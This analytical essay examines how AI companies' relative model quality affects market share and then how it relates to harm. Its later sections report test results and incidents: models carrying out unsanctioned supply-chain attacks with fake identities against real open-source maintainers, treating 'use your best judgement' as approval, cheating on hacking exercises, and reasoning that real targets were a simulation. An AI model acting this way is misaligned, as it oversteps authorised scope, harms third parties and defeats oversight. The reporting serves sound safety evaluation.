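Suppose three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, start with equal quality and a third of the market each, and a = 0.5. Alder then improves by 1 while Birch and Cedar improve by 2. Alder's share becomes

exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + 2 × exp(1)) = 1.65 / (1.65 + 5.44) = 23%

Alder's launch table would show clear progress over its previous model, yet the company has lost almost a third of its share. If all three had improved by 2, the shares would have stayed the same, because they depend only on differences in quality.

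However, this formula includes only people who buy one of the three products. Giving customers the option of buying nothing, with a quality of 0, adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum. If all three products start at a quality of −4, each attracts 9.6% of potential customers. After the same improvements, Alder attracts 11.4%, even though its share of sales has fallen from 33% to 23%. In a growing market, a company's revenue can therefore depend on how much its own model has improved as well as on its rivals.

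### What customers did when new models came out

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked the daily use of 249 models from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Customers adopted better models quickly, and demand levelled off within a few weeks.

Fradkin found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 didn't visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash overtook similar models without an obvious drop in the use of any of them. Claude's customers seem to have compared the new model mainly with its predecessor, while Gemini mostly attracted new use. Neither pattern fits the logit model, in which a new product takes customers from every rival in proportion to the rival's share.

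These are case studies without a control group, so other events could have affected demand. Total use of OpenRouter also grew about fivefold during the period, so a rival could have lost share to Claude or Gemini while its own use stayed level, as in the example of Alder.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro despite a higher price ($3 per million input tokens, against $1.25) and a lower score on a coding benchmark (60.4% without extended thinking, against 72.9%). This may be partly because Google at first limited developers' use of Gemini. Fradkin also suggests that Claude may have a stronger brand, better integration with coding tools, or strengths that benchmarks miss.

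The model can include these influences by replacing a × q with

a × q − b × price + h

where b measures how much customers dislike paying and h stands for everything else, such as distribution, habit and how well a model fits a customer's software. Suppose a is 0.05 per benchmark point and b is 0.3 per dollar. Gemini's advantage is then 0.05 × 12.5 for quality plus 0.3 × 1.75 for price, or 1.15 in total. In a market with only these two models, Claude would get 24%. It would need an h 1.15 higher than Gemini's just to draw level. The values of a and b here are invented. To estimate the real b, researchers would need to see how demand responds when a model's price changes.

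### Price, habit and revenue

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) examines why customers stay with expensive models. It cites an earlier study in which closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. Open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance at an average price of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models.

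By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, though their absolute use was still rising. This figure isn't fully comparable with the earlier one, which covers all closed models. But the shift is large, and the best closed models were still the most capable, so price probably explains it better than rank does.

A share of tokens can also be very different from a share of revenue, because open models are cheaper. With 23% of traffic, the four US laboratories would still receive about 71% of the spending if the rest of the traffic all went to open models and the 2025 average prices still applied.

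OpenRouter's data covers only part of the market. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from the platform, calls its data a representative cross-section of how developers and end users use models. Fradkin is more cautious because the platform doesn't cover use of ChatGPT's own app, and programming and role-playing apps account for a disproportionate share of its traffic.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chat users, found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two models and 52.9% had used three or more. Only 12 of 139 ChatGPT users had switched to it from another model, compared with 14 of 45 Claude users. This fits ChatGPT's position as most people's first chatbot. The sample was small and unusually comfortable with technology. These habits also may not apply to businesses, because adding a second chatbot is much easier than moving a company's software and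 carefully tuned prompts to another provider.

Revenue is hard to compare with a model's rank on an index because companies usually report it for the whole business, including older models, subscriptions and long contracts, while the leading model can change within weeks. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index, and named Jump Trading, Balyasny and Box as users of the Claude model. These examples show that a top-ranked model attracts business customers, but they don't show that those customers chose it for its rank.

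### High scores without many converts

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did well on tests in November 2026 but disappointed many users. According to thezvi, the technology publisher Every tried the model on its own coding, writing and design work and reported that "no one on our team who tried it switched back to it". The team found it worse at writing than its predecessor and said it stopped too early when building complete programs.

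In the same month, Astra came first on GDPx, a test of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for Astra, 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 10.1% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every task counts equally, Astra's lead over Fable is well within the margin of error, but its lead over the Gemini models is probably real, even though Neon was the model attracting praise online.

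Kan and colleagues say that most commentators don't work on problems hard enough to reveal the difference, and instead judge how pleasant a model is to use. They have an interest in defending their own benchmark, but they also call OpenAI's new models "extremely unpleasant to work with". Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more to do on this.

Both views may be right for different customers. Some users told Mowshowitz that Astra had solved mathematics problems that Claude couldn't. Others disliked talking to Astra but had Claude delegate difficult tasks to it. OpenAI still sells tokens to these customers, even though they prefer a rival's model. Kan and colleagues also note that many tasks aren't worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2. For customers with such tasks, additional quality has little effect on which model they choose.

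Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking is a less clear counter-example. It was more capable than DeepSeek R1 and came out more than nine months later, but people downloaded it about a tenth as often in its first month. Although R1 was weaker in absolute terms, it may have had a larger lead over its rivals, because it faced fewer strong open-weight competitors when it came out. R1 also attracted extraordinary press coverage. The download counts don't show how much each factor contributed, and they omit people who used either model through an online service.

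How a model compares with its rivals explains part of its commercial success. It explains more when customers are choosing between similarly priced models for a new task, and less when they are upgrading, buying the cheapest adequate model or keeping the one they know.

### Why harm can depend on an absolute level

If CAISI's formula for test tasks also applies to attacks on computer networks, an attack's chance of success depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the difficulty of breaking the network's defences. Suppose Alder's, Birch's and Cedar's models all start 2 points below that difficulty on the formula's scale, so each succeeds 12% of the time. If all three improve by 2 points, their ranks and market shares stay the same, but each model's success rate rises to 50%, about four times as high.

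Rivals can still affect the total harm. The additional risk from a release depends on what attackers can already use, and more incidents can occur when a model is widely used. If a model causes one incident per 100,000 uses and is used 10 million times, the expected total is 100 incidents. A model that is ten times as dangerous per use but is used only 100,000 times would be expected to cause 10.

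On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of whether models reach a fixed level of capability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate weaknesses. The model had to recover the password data of an administrator in the research department. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

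A company with similar defences would have reason to worry even if both Astra models ranked below their competitors. Comparing the two versions is useful because it shows that the attack also became faster and cheaper. A typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older version.

But AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and one Windows security feature was disabled. A fault in the router also gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't mean that these models can break into any well-defended organisation.

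### Astra and its predecessors on unsanctioned attacks

AISI also tests whether models attack targets that nobody asked them to attack. Before Astra's release, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) compared it with two earlier OpenAI models in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A *supply-chain attack* plants malicious code in software that the real target uses.

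The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios about difficult hacking exercises. In each, the instructions listed the permitted targets, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. An adapted version of Petri, the automated auditing tool, simulated the exercise and the outside world, mostly using Claude Opus 5. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns and without OpenAI's cyber safeguards.

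In the most serious runs, the tested model chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code, created fake identities and tried to get the project's maintainer to accept the code. Astra reached this last stage in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though it ran on fewer scenarios.

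The 22.9-point gap between Astra and Sol is too large to be due to chance. The researchers used 90 of the scenarios to measure behaviour broadly, after setting aside the ten that had provoked Astra most often in early testing. Even if all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, leaving only 90 independent results per model, the gap's margin of error would be about 11 points.

But the gap may not measure willingness alone. Runs often ended because the model couldn't solve a simulated CAPTCHA or get a disposable email address, so a more capable model would get further even if it were no more willing to attack. Souly and colleagues think some of Astra's unsanctioned behaviour may also have occurred because it suspected a simulation, but they still find the behaviour concerning.

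The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. On the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra attacked outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. Astra asked for permission in 82% of the runs on these scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The automated reply always told Astra to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval.

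OpenAI's own comparison with Sol, by contrast, favored Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that in realistic browsing and workplace settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that one simulation produced 34 serious warnings for Astra over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

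These findings are compatible with AISI's, since Astra can be safer than Sol in routine office work and more dangerous when it is stuck on a hacking exercise. A developer who claims that a new model is "safer than the last one" therefore needs to specify the setting. Such a claim also doesn't show how either model compares with Claude, which AISI didn't include in this test.

### Mythos 5 and Sol in the July runs

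AISI designed that test after an incident in its own laboratory. In July 2026, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol. In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

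The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warned that 17 against 2 is "a count, not a rate". AISI's report gives the number of runs per model, which makes a rough rate possible:

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 9 | 1 |
| Share of runs affected | 21% | 3% |

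Counting affected runs is fairer than counting actions because one agent's sustained effort produced most of the 17 actions. If the runs were independent and the two models equally prone to such behaviour, a difference this large would occur about one time in fifty.

However, the runs weren't independent. Later agents found and used public instructions and accounts that an earlier agent had left. OpenAI (2026) says Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed on GitHub, so part of Sol's misconduct depended on a rival's. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible without breaking the rules. The Hacker News notes that AISI's report doesn't establish that the two models faced matching conditions.

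The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each if the runs were split equally. A model that took unsanctioned actions in 30% of runs would still have about a 4% chance of taking none in nine runs, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence that these models were safer.

In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attacked, and Anthropic published its own analysis. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic later replayed the incident with different models from the same starting point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

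This is better evidence that the model itself was partly responsible. But the replays started from a situation that Mythos 5 had got into, which may have suited its tendencies more than the other models'. OpenAI's 2025 scheming tests had a similar problem because they used scenarios developed against its own models. The replays also can't show how often each model would get into such a situation.

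The companies' order also reverses on a different kind of misconduct. AISI measured how often models cheated in hacking exercises by using forbidden shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for Sol and 11.4% for GPT-5.5, against 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. A single ranking of companies by how well their models behave would hide this difference.

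### Why there is no common incident rate

Companies that didn't lead the indices also had real incidents in 2026. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* says Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Moonshot AI had all disclosed cases of unwanted behaviour by their agents. In several cases, the agents gained access to real organisations' systems, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

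Some cases shared a cause outside the models. The testing company Irregular ran exercises for both Anthropic and OpenAI that were supposed to be offline, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Claude models gained access to three real organisations. An OpenAI model broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target.

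The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three Claude models, identified the systems as real and carried on. Mythos 5 also identified them as real, but then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal prototype, stopped. This suggests that one company's models have improved, but the evidence is only three cases.

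Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, a rate of about 2 per 100,000. This rate can't be compared with AISI's 10 in 122 because AISI gave its agents internet access, while many of Anthropic's runs presumably had no connection through which a model could reach a real target.

The number of incidents the public hears about is roughly

reported incidents = runs × rate per run × share detected and disclosed

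Suppose Alder's company runs 100,000 tests with an incident rate of 1 in 10,000, and detects and discloses 80% of incidents, so it reports 8. Birch's company runs 20,000 tests with an incident rate of 1 in 2,000, and detects and discloses 20%, so it reports 2. Alder's model would look four times worse in the news, even though Birch's has five times as many incidents per test.

For AI companies, outsiders rarely know any of the three quantities on the right. The published cases therefore show that serious incidents can happen at companies of different rank, but not whether leading companies have more or fewer of them per run.

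### Do companies that fall behind take more risks?

Rivals could also affect harm indirectly, by changing how much risk a company accepts. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that managers judge results against a target, or *aspiration level*, which depends on the firm's own past and on comparable firms. When results fall short, managers look for something to change. A simplified version is

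aspiration = w × own past result + (1 − w) × peers' result

where w is the weight managers give to their own past. Suppose Alder's company has 30% of a market, up from 25% a year ago, while its main competitors average 35%. If its managers look only at the past (w = 1), they are 5 points above their target. If they look only at competitors (w = 0), they are 5 points below it and have more reason to gamble.

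Henrich Greve tested this idea on American radio stations in *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998). Changing a station's format is risky because it can drive away existing listeners. Greve found that stations became less likely to change format as their performance rose relative to their own past and to other stations. In a 2003 study of Japanese shipbuilders, he found that firms spent more on research and launched more innovations when their performance was low relative to their aspirations.

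Greve studied risks to the firms themselves, whereas a dangerous model also puts other people at risk, so it would be a stretch to conclude that an AI company in second place will release dangerous models. A company that is behind could also cut prices or improve its product instead of weakening its safeguards.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is a counter-example. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of attack AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed this. GPT-6 Astra was then behind three Claude models on Artificial Analysis's index, which gave OpenAI a competitive reason to release a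 successor quickly, but it held the model back for failing its own standard. Public attention after the Hugging Face attack may also have influenced the decision.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, led GDPx's alignment tasks with 37.6%, compared with 9.3% for the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.2. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which runs GDPx, attributed much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. The 206 tasks cover 11 fields, about 19 per field, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. Despite this lead, Mowshowitz considered Astra "pretty misaligned" because it often went beyond what users had asked for.
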